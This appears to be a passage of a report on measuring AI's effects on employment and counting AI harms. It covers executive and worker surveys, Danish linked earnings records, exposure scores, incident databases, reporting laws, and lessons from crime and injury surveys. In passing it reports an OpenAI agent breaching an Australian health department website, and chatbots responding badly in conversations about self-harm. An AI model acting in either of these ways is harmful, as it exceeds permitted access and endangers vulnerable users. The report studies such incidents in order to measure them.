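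Their forecasts for the next three years were gloomier. Only 63% expected no effect, while 18% expected a cut of less than 5% and 8% expected a larger one. The average was a cut of 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. To calculate it, Yotzov and colleagues counted each small change as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%. The 7.5% is a guess, because the category for large changes has no upper limit. If the 8% of firms that expect large cuts lost 15% of their staff on average, the average cut across all firms would be about 1.3%.

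About 3,000 US employees answered the same questions in December 2025. They expected employment to rise by 0.5%, while US executives expected it to fall by 1.2%. At an employer with 1,000 staff, that would mean five more jobs by the employees' forecast and 12 fewer by the executives'. The employees also expected a smaller rise in sales per worker, 0.9% against 2.3%.

Executives may know something that employees don't. In Britain, Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the firms that expected AI to reduce their workforce how the reduction would happen. The firms expected about two-thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving. Employees can notice when a colleague leaves, but they are unlikely to notice a vacancy that their employer never advertised.

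The executives may still be wrong. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over the next three years, and by the following winter they expected a cut of 1.4%. Their one-year forecasts of their own firms' total employment have a decent record, although for each extra point of growth they forecast, actual growth was only about half a point higher. Forecasting how much of a change AI will cause is much harder. The panels also leave out firms that don't exist yet, where AI might create jobs. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the questions twice a year, so by early 2029 these forecasts can be compared with what executives report happened.

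### Danish surveys joined to earnings records

Statisticians with linked records can measure AI's effects on jobs without asking people what those effects were. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* by following the pay and hours of Danish workers who had answered their surveys on chatbots.

Humlum and Vestergaard chose 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accounting, software development, office work and teaching. For each occupation, they randomly selected workplaces and invited every worker there in that occupation. They sent each of the two survey rounds to 115,000 workers through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and about 22% completed the survey. In a check that few AI surveys have made, they also randomly varied the incentives for taking part and found that their results did not depend on how willing people were to respond.

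Because Statistics Denmark had picked the workers from its registers, it could link each person's answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation going back to 2008. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people who adopted AI with the change among similar people who did not.

Suppose chatbot users earned 40,000 kroner a month before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 42,000 after it, while non-users' pay rose from 38,000 to 39,900. Users earned more throughout, but both groups' pay rose by 5%, so the estimated effect of chatbots is zero. The Danish data look much like this. Chatbot users earned 4% more than comparable non-users, or 9% more if their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, but those gaps existed before ChatGPT's release.

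The estimated effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero two years after ChatGPT's launch, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. The current version of the paper uses records up to December 2024. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), used records up to June 2024 and ruled out effects above 1%.

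Chatbot users did change occupation more often than non-users. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few people switched to noticeably change the average. These results also make the estimates of zero effect somewhat more credible, since the method could evidently detect a change where there was one.

Humlum and Vestergaard made the same comparison between workplaces and found that those that encouraged chatbot use did not differ from the others in employment, hiring or departures. Young people's employment in the 11 occupations fell in Denmark, as it has in the United States, but the workplaces that had adopted AI did not drive the decline.

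The method measures only differences between adopters and everyone else, a limitation Humlum and Vestergaard discuss at length. If employers of both kinds hired fewer juniors because they expected chatbots to improve, the comparison would not show the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard offer several checks, including evidence that the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and that almost no non-users thought AI had affected their pay. The stable share is weaker evidence for young workers than for the rest, since it can hide a shift from junior to senior staff.

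The study also surveyed workers but not their employers, so its information on employers' AI policies comes only from workers. Colleagues at the same workplace mostly gave matching answers, so questioning several workers seems a workable way to learn whether an employer encourages chatbot use, but workers could not have reported its AI budget or hiring plans. The records end in December 2024, so the results do not show what has happened since.

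### What exposure scores measure

The United States has no equivalent survey, so most American studies use exposure measures in place of data on use. An exposure measure scores an occupation by how much of its work AI could do. Researchers typically judge whether AI could do or considerably speed up each of the occupation's tasks. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks and AI could help with six, it scores 0.6.

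Everyone in an occupation gets the same exposure score, including people who have never used a chatbot. But in the Danish survey, the 11 occupations explained only 10.6% of the variation in whether employers encouraged chatbot use. The age, size, productivity and other recorded features of firms explained 1.3% of the variation within occupations. Occupation would probably explain more across the whole economy, since all 11 occupations are highly exposed. Still, two accountants with the same score can work under very different conditions.

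In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own categories, which rate occupations' exposure to AI as low, moderate, high or very high. According to TechInformed, the agency combined five outside sources. Three estimate what AI could do, and two use records of what people did with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The "very high" category has 206 occupations.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) cautions that its categories are relative, so some occupations would rank "very high" even if AI could do very little. The categories don't estimate how likely an occupation is to adopt AI or how many workers AI will replace, and they don't separate AI that does a person's work from AI that helps with it. The three theoretical sources also assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, which makes them badly out of date.

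The agency projects growth in some high-scoring occupations and decline in others. Customer service representatives and web developers both rank "very high", but the agency expects employment to fall by 5% in the first occupation and grow by nearly 4% in the second by 2035. Other kinds of automation also affect employment. The agency expects the number of telephone operators to fall by nearly 28%, which it attributes to automated phone systems.

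Exposure scores have one advantage over data on use. Firms that choose to adopt AI may be growing or shrinking for other reasons, whereas nobody chooses an occupation's score, and researchers can set it using data from before ChatGPT existed.

### American graduates and young workers

Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, extended exposure scores to college majors. For each major, they found which occupations its recent graduates had historically entered and averaged those occupations' scores. If half of a major's graduates went into an occupation scoring 0.6 and half into one scoring 0.3, the major would score 0.45. They then sorted majors into ten groups and used graduation, employment and earnings records to follow successive graduating classes.

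After ChatGPT's release, graduates from the tenth of majors most exposed to AI became five percentage points less likely to have a job in the quarter after graduation, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) lists computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education among the least. About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the industries that hire these graduates, and the other half from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors such as restaurants and retail. The losses shrank as graduates gained experience but had not disappeared by the end of the data.

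A study of occupations would have missed much of this, because a computer science graduate who works in a shop counts as a shop worker. The Census researchers could see it only because their records link each graduate's degree to her employer.

The study gives strong evidence that something went wrong for these graduates, but weaker evidence that AI caused it. Hill (2026) points out in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that technology companies began cutting back before ChatGPT appeared, and that earnings in the most exposed group were already weakening. Hill still thinks it increasingly likely that AI is adding to the damage, which seems fair.

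Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, tested whether monetary policy, rather than AI, could explain falling employment among young workers. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the fifth of industries and states most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Tucker estimated that changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, but found no evidence that they explain the sudden drop in hiring.

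| Study | Data | How it measures AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish survey joined to earnings records, to December 2024 | Workers' answers about use and employer policy | No average effect above 2% on earnings or hours |
| Tucker | US employer–employee records, to mid-2025 | Exposure of industries within states | Employment at ages 22–24 down 12% in the most exposed fifth |
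| Orr and colleagues | US graduation records joined to earnings records | Exposure of college majors | Initial employment down 5 points and earnings down 13% in the most exposed tenth |

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll data from the processor ADP up to June 2026, found no widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

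The household survey (CPS) shows less sign of harm. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether they compared it with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, but it still showed no increase.

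These results conflict less than they appear to. The CPS counts a graduate who waits tables as employed, so it would miss most of the earnings loss. The fall in initial employment is also concentrated in the most exposed majors. If the most exposed tenth of majors has a tenth of graduates, a five-point fall in their employment rate lowers the overall graduate rate by only half a point. That would be hard to detect in the CPS, which interviews relatively few recent graduates.

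### Who can answer which part

Nobody can observe how many jobs there would be without AI, and the people an agency could ask are all badly placed to estimate it.

A software company that hired too many people during the pandemic may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since investors are likely to prefer that explanation. Another company may keep quiet about AI to avoid upsetting its staff. The confidentiality of an official survey should weaken both motives, but a manager may still not know how many people the firm would have employed without AI.

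Dismissed workers usually know only what the employer tells them about why they lost their jobs. If a call centre closes, its staff may not know whether the work went to a chatbot or to another country, or whether the customers left. But they can report what they did before, how long they took to find another job and what it pays.

Jobs that employers never create are the hardest effect to measure, because there is no dismissed worker to interview and the manager may never have recorded the vacancy. They may also be the largest effect, judging by Tucker's findings on hiring and the British executives' forecasts.

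| Question | Best source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions use AI, and since when? | Firm survey | Managers don't know about all use |
| Which tasks have changed? | Worker survey | Workers may not notice AI inside other software |
| Has the firm left posts unfilled or stopped recruiting for a role? | Firm survey | Relies on memory and candour |
| Have jobs, hires and pay changed? | Payroll and tax records | The records give no reason |
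| What happened to people who lost a job or could not find one? | Person survey joined to earnings records | The person may not know the cause |
| How many jobs would there be without AI? | Comparison of adopters and non-adopters in linked data | Misses effects that both groups share |

Surveys would therefore do better to ask for facts than for causes. A manager can say when the firm started using a chatbot in customer service and whether it has hired for that department since. Analysts can then compare the firm's hiring with that of similar firms without chatbots.

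Both surveys also need answers from non-users. In the Danish survey, 4% of workers who had never used a chatbot at work reported extra work because of AI. Among teachers the figure was 10%, and most of that work was monitoring and responding to students' AI use. Similarly, a translation agency that uses no AI may lose half its customers to it, but the Census Bureau plans to ask only AI users its employment questions, so the agency would not be asked.

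### Layoff notices with an AI box

Layoff notices might be a way to track AI's effects on jobs without surveys. Federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice before they close a site or lay off 50 or more people there. Some states have stricter rules, and in 2025 New York added a box to its form for employers to tick if AI or other automation was a reason for the layoffs. The notices cost little to collect, and they include the employer, the place and the date.

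Layoff notices would be a very poor count of jobs lost to AI. The law does not cover small employers, small layoffs, or vacancies that a firm decides not to fill. If the pattern that British executives expect also held in America, two-thirds of the reduction in jobs could never appear in a notice. Some of the remaining third would be people who left voluntarily or were laid off in groups too small to report.

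The tick is also weak evidence. States generally make these notices public, so an employer that ticks the box is telling its staff, its customers and the press that it replaced people with software. Some may be happy to do so to impress investors, but many others will have reason to leave the box empty. An empty box could mean that AI played no part, that the person completing the form didn't know, or that the company's lawyers advised against ticking it, so a low count would not show that AI layoffs are rare.

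The Census Bureau could measure how much publicity distorts employers' answers. Large employers that file notices are also in the population it samples for the BTOS, so it could ask them the same question confidentially and compare the replies. If many employers blamed AI privately but left the box on the public notice empty, the public count would be too low by roughly the difference.

The layoff notices would be more useful for finding workers to interview than for counting layoffs by cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could sample layoffs that employers did and didn't blame on AI, then interview the workers some months later about their old tasks and new jobs. If it also linked the workers to their earnings records, it could see whether earnings took longer to recover after the layoffs blamed on AI.

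## Counting AI incidents from reports

Incident counts have the same weakness as New York's layoff notices. They include a case only if someone notices the harm, connects it to AI and tells somebody who keeps a record.

Records of AI incidents come from three sources. Researchers build databases from news stories. Some laws require companies to report certain incidents to the authorities. And people who have been harmed can complain to a consumer or cybercrime agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission or the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in the United States.

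### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database collects links, mostly to news articles, and human editors decide which ones describe an incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the database's submissions.

The database had reached incident 1618 by the end of July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), written by one of its editors, lists 148 new entries for the previous three months, compared with 101 for August to October 2025 in Atherton's 2025 roundup. But at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because reports of fake election videos there led Atherton to search back through local coverage. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Incidents can also be added years after they happen. One of the 148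 is a wrongful arrest from June 2021.

The other main database is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries. It held about 18,935 entries on 10 November 2026, up from the OECD's total of 14,557 in late April, an average increase of roughly 22 a day.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automatic process. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, then check the individual articles. Another model writes a summary and looks for earlier entries on the same event. The OECD doesn't verify the stories. An article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become a separate entry.

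Hazards, which are events that could lead to harm, made up 37% of the total in spring 2026. The category is broad. The monitor's hazards from early November include a forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years, Norway's limits on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts.

Both databases tend to miss harms that build up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 child-related incidents from these two databases and a third. It notes that growing dependency or subtle persuasion rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. All the accounts came from journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms, and none from children.

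Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD monitor is a good guide to how often incidents happen. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the AI Incident Database's driverless-car entries with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing them. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database had at most four incidents in a month, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and allowing for late news coverage barely raised it. Some mismatch was inevitable because the database also covered other states and cars with human drivers, but there is little sign that news coverage followed the number of crashes.

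### One phone call, three records

In May 2026, scammers called a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area and used an apparent AI clone of her daughter's voice to fake a kidnapping. The AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 1505.

For the fraud to enter the database, the mother had to discover it and suspect that AI had produced the voice. She or someone else had to tell a journalist, the journalist had to publish the story, and a contributor or editor had to find it. Suppose 80% of victims discover the fraud, half of those suspect AI, 30% of those tell someone, the press covers 2% of these cases, and the database picks up half of the stories. Then about one fraud in 800 would become an entry.

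Complaints to government agencies don't depend on a journalist covering the case, so they should capture more incidents. But an agency knows only what victims tell it. Someone who loses money to an email written by a chatbot usually has no reason to mention AI, so the agency would record the fraud but not the use of AI. Some victims may complain to their bank instead, and others may complain to several agencies, which creates duplicates.

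The company that made the voice-cloning software probably never heard about the call, so it could not have reported it. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, found that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents in the database since 2023.

Company reports are better suited to failures that a company can see in its own systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website, and OpenAI was well placed to trace the breach to its agent. The Australian government has since announced an AI safety regulator that will require companies to report such incidents quickly, according to the OECD monitor's summary.

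| Where a case can be lost | News database | Complaint to an agency | Company report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | Victim doesn't discover the harm | Victim doesn't discover the harm | Company doesn't see what users do with its product |
| Not traced to AI | Nobody suspects AI | Victim doesn't mention AI | Company doesn't connect the harm to its system |
| Not reported | Nobody tells a journalist | Victim tells only the bank, or nobody | Case falls below the legal threshold |
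| Not published | Press ignores it, or editors miss it | Agency's totals don't separate AI cases | Authority keeps the report private |

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules now require reports about AI incidents in general, though one of them may not apply for some time.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days | January 2026 |
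| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and organisations that use them | Usually 15 days | August 2026 in the original Act |

The last start date is uncertain because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for most systems. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and a similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027.

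The two state laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. They would not require a report about the Bay Area call, a biased hiring tool or a lawyer's invented citations. The EU rules cover more, because they apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and public services. But Mengesha and colleagues argue that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out harms that most people would call serious.

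None of these rules alone would produce a public count. California and New York don't require publication, and the EU reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. Companies can collect much fuller records of their own systems' failures, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse those records unless companies share them.

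Road safety is an exception. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Researchers can use the resulting figures, although several reports may cover the same crash.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats the scope of compulsory reporting as an open question. Who receives the reports also matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, some run by regulators and some by agencies without regulatory powers. A statistical agency has no regulatory powers, and its duty of confidentiality could make companies more willing to report near misses.

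### What counts as an incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
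- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. The AI Incident Database puts harm and "near harm" in a single category, so its total and the OECD's incident total measure different things.

A standard form would make reports easier to compare. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposal, which has 29 fields. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how AI was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

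The form suits people investigating a single incident better than statisticians. The date and country are optional, and without them nobody can calculate how many incidents a country had in a year. The number of people affected is also optional. The form includes a question about how widely the system was deployed, but the answers are broad categories, from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries, so they can't serve as the denominator for an incident rate.

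The industry and business-function fields would also be useful to a statistical agency. The industry field uses the international classification that many official statistics follow, so an agency could compare incidents with employment in the same industry. The business-function field includes marketing, customer service and accounting, which overlap with the functions in the Census Bureau's AI supplement.

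#### A scam written with AI

If a criminal uses a chatbot to write an email that tricks a pensioner out of $2,000, this is an incident under the OECD's definition because the use of AI led to a loss of property. The form would record it as "intentional misuse", a category that applies even when the software works as designed.

But a fraud can meet the definition even if it would have happened without AI. If the criminal wrote the email and used a chatbot only to correct the spelling, the case might still qualify. As more criminals use AI for routine tasks, a larger share of ordinary fraud could count as AI incidents, even if the total amount of fraud stayed the same.

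The OECD monitor's language models seem to apply a stricter test. They classified a Turkish scam as an incident because AI's imitation of victims' writing style was "pivotal" to the deception. The test is sensible, but it isn't part of the formal definition, and somebody would have to investigate each fraud to apply it. An agency could instead publish separate figures for frauds that depended on AI, frauds in which it played a minor part, and frauds in which its role is unknown, which would probably be the largest category.

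#### A wrong benefit decision

Suppose a government office stops a woman's disability payments after a computer system wrongly flags her claim. Losing the money harms her, and the decision may also violate her rights. Whether this counts as an AI incident depends partly on the software. The OECD defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. A system that scores risk using patterns in past claims would qualify, but a rule that stops payments above a fixed income probably would not.

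A caseworker may also have approved the decision. The OECD form allows for this by letting the person reporting select several kinds of involvement, such as AI as a contributing factor and overreliance by the operator.

The error may remain hidden unless the claimant appeals. If she wins, her case could be counted months after the decision, and if she gives up, it may never be counted. The OECD monitor recorded a warning from Bulgaria's ombudsman about a proposed automated review of disability decisions, but classified it as a hazard because no one had yet lost a payment.

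A single fault can affect thousands of claimants, so the total also depends on whether the agency counts events or people harmed. Mengesha and colleagues faced this problem when they searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Nearly all of those conversations came from two entries that described broad patterns rather than single events.

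### Why reports can double while harm per user falls

Stanford's AI Index, which draws on the AI Incident Database, recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) interprets the rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing efforts to make AI safe. That may be true, but the counts can't show it, because they also depend on how many people use AI, how readily they recognise its role, and how interested the press is. Atherton told Booth that greater press scrutiny explains part of the rise. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the counts for past years also keep changing as editors add old cases.

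In this invented example, reports double although the number of people harmed stays the same.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 20 million |
| People harmed per million users | 100 | 50 |
| People harmed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of them who connect the harm to AI | 40% | 50% |
| Share of those whose case is reported | 25% | 40% |
| Reports | 100 | 200 |

Dividing reports by users gives 10 per million in both years. This corrects for growth in use, which had made the danger appear to grow. It doesn't correct for changes in awareness or reporting, so the rate stays flat even though harm per user has halved.

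A crash rate can be estimated for driverless cars because both the crashes and the distance driven are at least partly known. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to about 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate based on milestones published by Waymo, the largest operator, and on two estimates of its share of the industry. Using only the higher share gives about 137 million miles and a rate of 7.5, still clearly below the 2024 rate.

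Their estimates for chatbots and self-harm are much less certain. They calculated that Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the share fell from 60% to 33%. These figures depend on the assumption that OpenAI's data on its own users and models apply to every company. They also rely on tests with deliberately difficult conversations, which could make the estimated share of bad responses too high in both years.

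The news databases gave a very different impression of the same harm. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. When Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The OECD tries to correct for press interest by dividing incidents and hazards by all AI-related news events. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (January 2026) reported that this proportion was stable, and according to the monitor's website it has now fallen. The calculation shows that the total number of incidents and hazards has risen partly because there is more AI news. But the proportion would also fall if newspapers published more stories about AI companies' share prices, even if AI harmed no fewer people.

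*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, compares an index of incidents with AI use and finds that use has grown substantially faster. It suggests that journalists may increasingly ignore routine incidents. If so, reduced coverage explains some of the apparent fall in incidents per use.

### Denominators an agency could supply

The right denominator depends on the harm, and for many harms it isn't the number of AI users.

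| Harm | Suitable denominator | Possible official source |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car crashes | Miles driven | Compulsory mileage reports to a transport agency |
| Dangerous advice from a chatbot | People who ask chatbots for that kind of advice, and how often | Survey of individuals |
| Scams that use AI | People whom scammers contacted | Survey of individuals |
| Wrong benefit decisions | Decisions made with AI | Benefit offices' own records |
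| Workplace injuries involving AI | Hours worked alongside the system | Surveys of workers and employers |

Existing surveys of AI use could supply part of the second row, but they mostly ask about work, and someone who uses a chatbot to draft reports doesn't face the same risks as a teenager who confides in one. An agency would need to ask what people use AI for, and to include people under 18, whom many surveys leave out.

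Scams are harder because the victims need not use AI. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in deepfake scams, and they could classify voice-clone fraud only by using a broad population as the denominator instead of the people criminals had targeted. A survey could ask people whether they had received a suspicious call that imitated someone they knew. This would also count failed attempts, which almost never reach a news database.

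The denominator also has to stay consistent over time. When the Census Bureau broadened its AI question in November 2025, the measured number of business incidents per AI-using firm would have fallen by about 40% even if nothing had changed at any firm. A steady error matters less, because a survey that overstates use by a tenth every year distorts the level of the incident rate but not its trend.

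An AI incident rate based on reports depends on who chooses to report, even if its denominator is exact. Police records of crime have the same limitation, and the usual remedy is to ask a random sample of people what happened to them.

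## Asking people about harm: what crime and injury surveys show

Since 1973 the US government has asked random samples of people whether anyone has attacked them, robbed them or stolen from them. The FBI has compiled a count of crimes from local police figures since 1930, but by the 1960s a presidential commission suspected that this count missed a great deal. The commission's trial surveys of households found far more crime than the police had recorded. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2011–2020* (Morgan and Thompson, 2022) describes the survey that followed, now called the National Crime Victimization Survey, as complementing the police count by measuring crimes the police never hear about.

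Census Bureau interviewers ask everyone aged 12 or over in each sampled household about crimes they experienced in the past six months, and return every six months for three and a half years. They also ask victims whether the police found out about the crime. In 2024 the police heard about almost half of violent crimes, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*. The share was 73% for robbery, 69% for aggravated assault, 40% for simple assault and 24% for rape and sexual assault. In a town with 100 robberies and 100 rapes, the police would hear about 73 of the robberies and 24 of the rapes, so their records would show about three times as many robberies as rapes.

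### Why the two crime counts disagree

Between 1973 and 1990 the police-recorded violent crime rate rose by about 75%, while the survey rate barely changed. In *Understanding Crime Incidence Statistics*, Albert Biderman and James Lynch (1991) traced much of the difference to the crimes each series counted and the denominators it used. The survey leaves out crimes against businesses and children under 12. It also reports burglary per household, while the FBI divides by population.

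The choice of denominator affects the trend in crime rates. If a town has 1,000 burglaries a year while it grows from 10,000 people in 4,000 households to 11,000 people in 5,000 households, the rate per person falls by 9% and the rate per household by 20%. As police forces computerised and hired more staff, they also probably recorded more of what people told them, which would raise the police count even if crime stayed the same.

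The series diverged again in 2000. In *True Crime Stories?*, Rand and Rennison recount that the FBI announced in May 2001 that violent crime had stopped falling, and two weeks later the Bureau of Justice Statistics announced that it had fallen by 15%, the largest drop in the survey's history. Such gaps can arise because the survey counts simple assault as violent crime and the FBI's violent crime rate does not, so a fall in minor fights would show up only in the survey.

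In 2022 the survey's violent crime rate rose from 16.5 to 23.5 per 1,000 people, while the FBI first estimated a small decline. Timing explains some of the difference, since people interviewed in January 2022 were describing the second half of 2021. In *The UCR vs NCVS Conundrum*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher (2024) thinks the two series agree on the most important point, that violent crime in 2022 was well below its 1990s level.

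Lynch and Lynn Addington (2007) argue in *Understanding Crime Statistics* against trying to make the two series match, and treat the series as complementary measures with different errors. Lauritsen and Lopez (2025), in *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, also advise looking at both before deciding whether crime has changed.

Because the survey asks whether the police were told, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (2025) can show a separate rate, going back to 1993, for violent crimes that came to police attention. This rate can be compared with police records, much as the household employment count that BLS adjusts to the payroll definition can be compared with the payroll count. If the rate stays flat while police records rise, the police are probably recording more of what they hear. Police records also have gaps. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the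 Nation, 2025* (2026) had data from 87% of enrolled agencies, covering 96% of the population.

### What the 1992 redesign did to the rates

The early survey relied on fairly general questions and never asked directly about rape. In January 1992 interviewers began using a new questionnaire with half the sample and kept using the old one with the other half for about 18 months. The new version gave respondents many more prompts, such as places where something might have happened and people who might have done it, including relatives and acquaintances.

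Kindermann, Lynch and Cantor (1997), in *Effects of the Redesign on Victimization Estimates*, found that the new questionnaire produced a violent crime rate about 50% higher than the old one over the same period. The rape rate was about two and a half times as high, but the robbery rate hardly changed. The increases were larger for crimes that victims had not reported to the police.

The Bureau used the overlap to make the older figures comparable with the new ones, adjusting each type of crime separately. It split the sample again in January 2024, when it began running another redesigned questionnaire alongside the old one.

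The robbery rate probably changed little under the new wording because people know when someone has robbed them. Many harms from AI are more like the assaults that people mentioned only after an interviewer described something similar. The first official rate of AI harm will therefore depend heavily on the prompts, and if better prompts later raise that rate, the increase could easily be mistaken for a rise in harm.

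### Workplace injuries: asking employers, then workers

The closest precedent for a paired survey of AI harm is in workplace safety. Each year BLS asks more than 200,000 workplaces how many injuries and illnesses their staff suffered. Employers are supposed to answer from logs that federal safety rules require many of them to keep. The logs cover "recordable" cases, such as those that lead to days off work or medical treatment beyond first aid.

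Researchers check this survey against other lists, such as workers' compensation claims. If employers report 600 injuries to BLS, insurers hold 700 claims, and 420 injuries appear on both lists, then the survey counted 60% of the injuries insurers knew about. If it also counted 60% of the others, there were 1,000 injuries in total and the survey missed 400. That assumption probably makes the estimate too low, because an employer that discourages claims is also likely to leave injuries out of its log.

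Estimates of the undercount vary widely. Leigh, Marcin and Miller (2004), in *An Estimate of the U.S. Government's Undercount of Nonfatal Occupational Injuries*, estimated that the survey missed between 33% and 69% of injuries. Rosenman and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, estimated that it missed 61% in Michigan, or up to 68% after allowing for cases that appeared on none of the lists.

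Some of the missing cases are never logged. Rogers (2020), in *The Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Respondent Follow-Up Survey*, describes how BLS went back in 2015 to employers that had answered the injury survey and found that keeping such logs was not widespread. BLS has not settled on a main cause of the missing cases. The possible causes it lists include patchy record-keeping, confusion over which cases count, and reasons for both workers and employers not to report them.

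BLS therefore tried asking workers directly. *Overview of the Results of the Household Survey of Occupational Injuries* (Yu and Monaco, 2020) describes a pilot that took several years to prepare, including three rounds of cognitive testing. Between August 2017 and July 2018, interviewers called randomly chosen phone numbers, 90% of them mobile, and asked adults who had worked in the past year about injuries and illnesses related to any of their jobs. The response rate was 14.4%.

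| Stage of the pilot | People | Share of eligible workers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible workers who began the main survey | 4,133 | 100% |
| Said yes to the first question about injury or illness | 339 | 8.2% |
| Said yes only after hearing examples | 417 | 10.1% |
| Reported any injury or illness | 756 | 18.3% |
| Case that two BLS specialists both judged recordable | 145 | 3.5% |

The examples more than doubled the number of people who said yes, much as the new prompts in the crime survey had done. Then two specialists read each worker's description and cut the total by four-fifths. Many of the excluded answers described real injuries that were too minor to count, and many were too thin to classify. The specialists disagreed about 24% of the cases, or roughly 180. If all of those were recordable, the rate would be 7.9% instead of 3.5%.

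About 17% of people who reported an injury hung up partway through the interview, compared with 5% of everyone else, partly because they had more questions to answer. Only 16.4% of people who finished the interview had reported an injury, so discarding incomplete interviews would have lowered the injury rate by two percentage points. Nearly 14% of those asked to name their employer refused, which would be a problem for any survey designed to match workers' answers to their employers'.

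BLS published no weighted estimates, and Yu and Monaco warn against comparing the 3.5% with the employer survey. They doubt that even a better questionnaire would produce directly comparable rates, and see a household survey as a complementary source. The pilot's questions were not designed around the employer survey's definition, and BLS later set out to rebuild them around it. For AI, this suggests deciding what counts as a harm before writing either the household or the employer questionnaire.

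### Harm suffered, seen and feared

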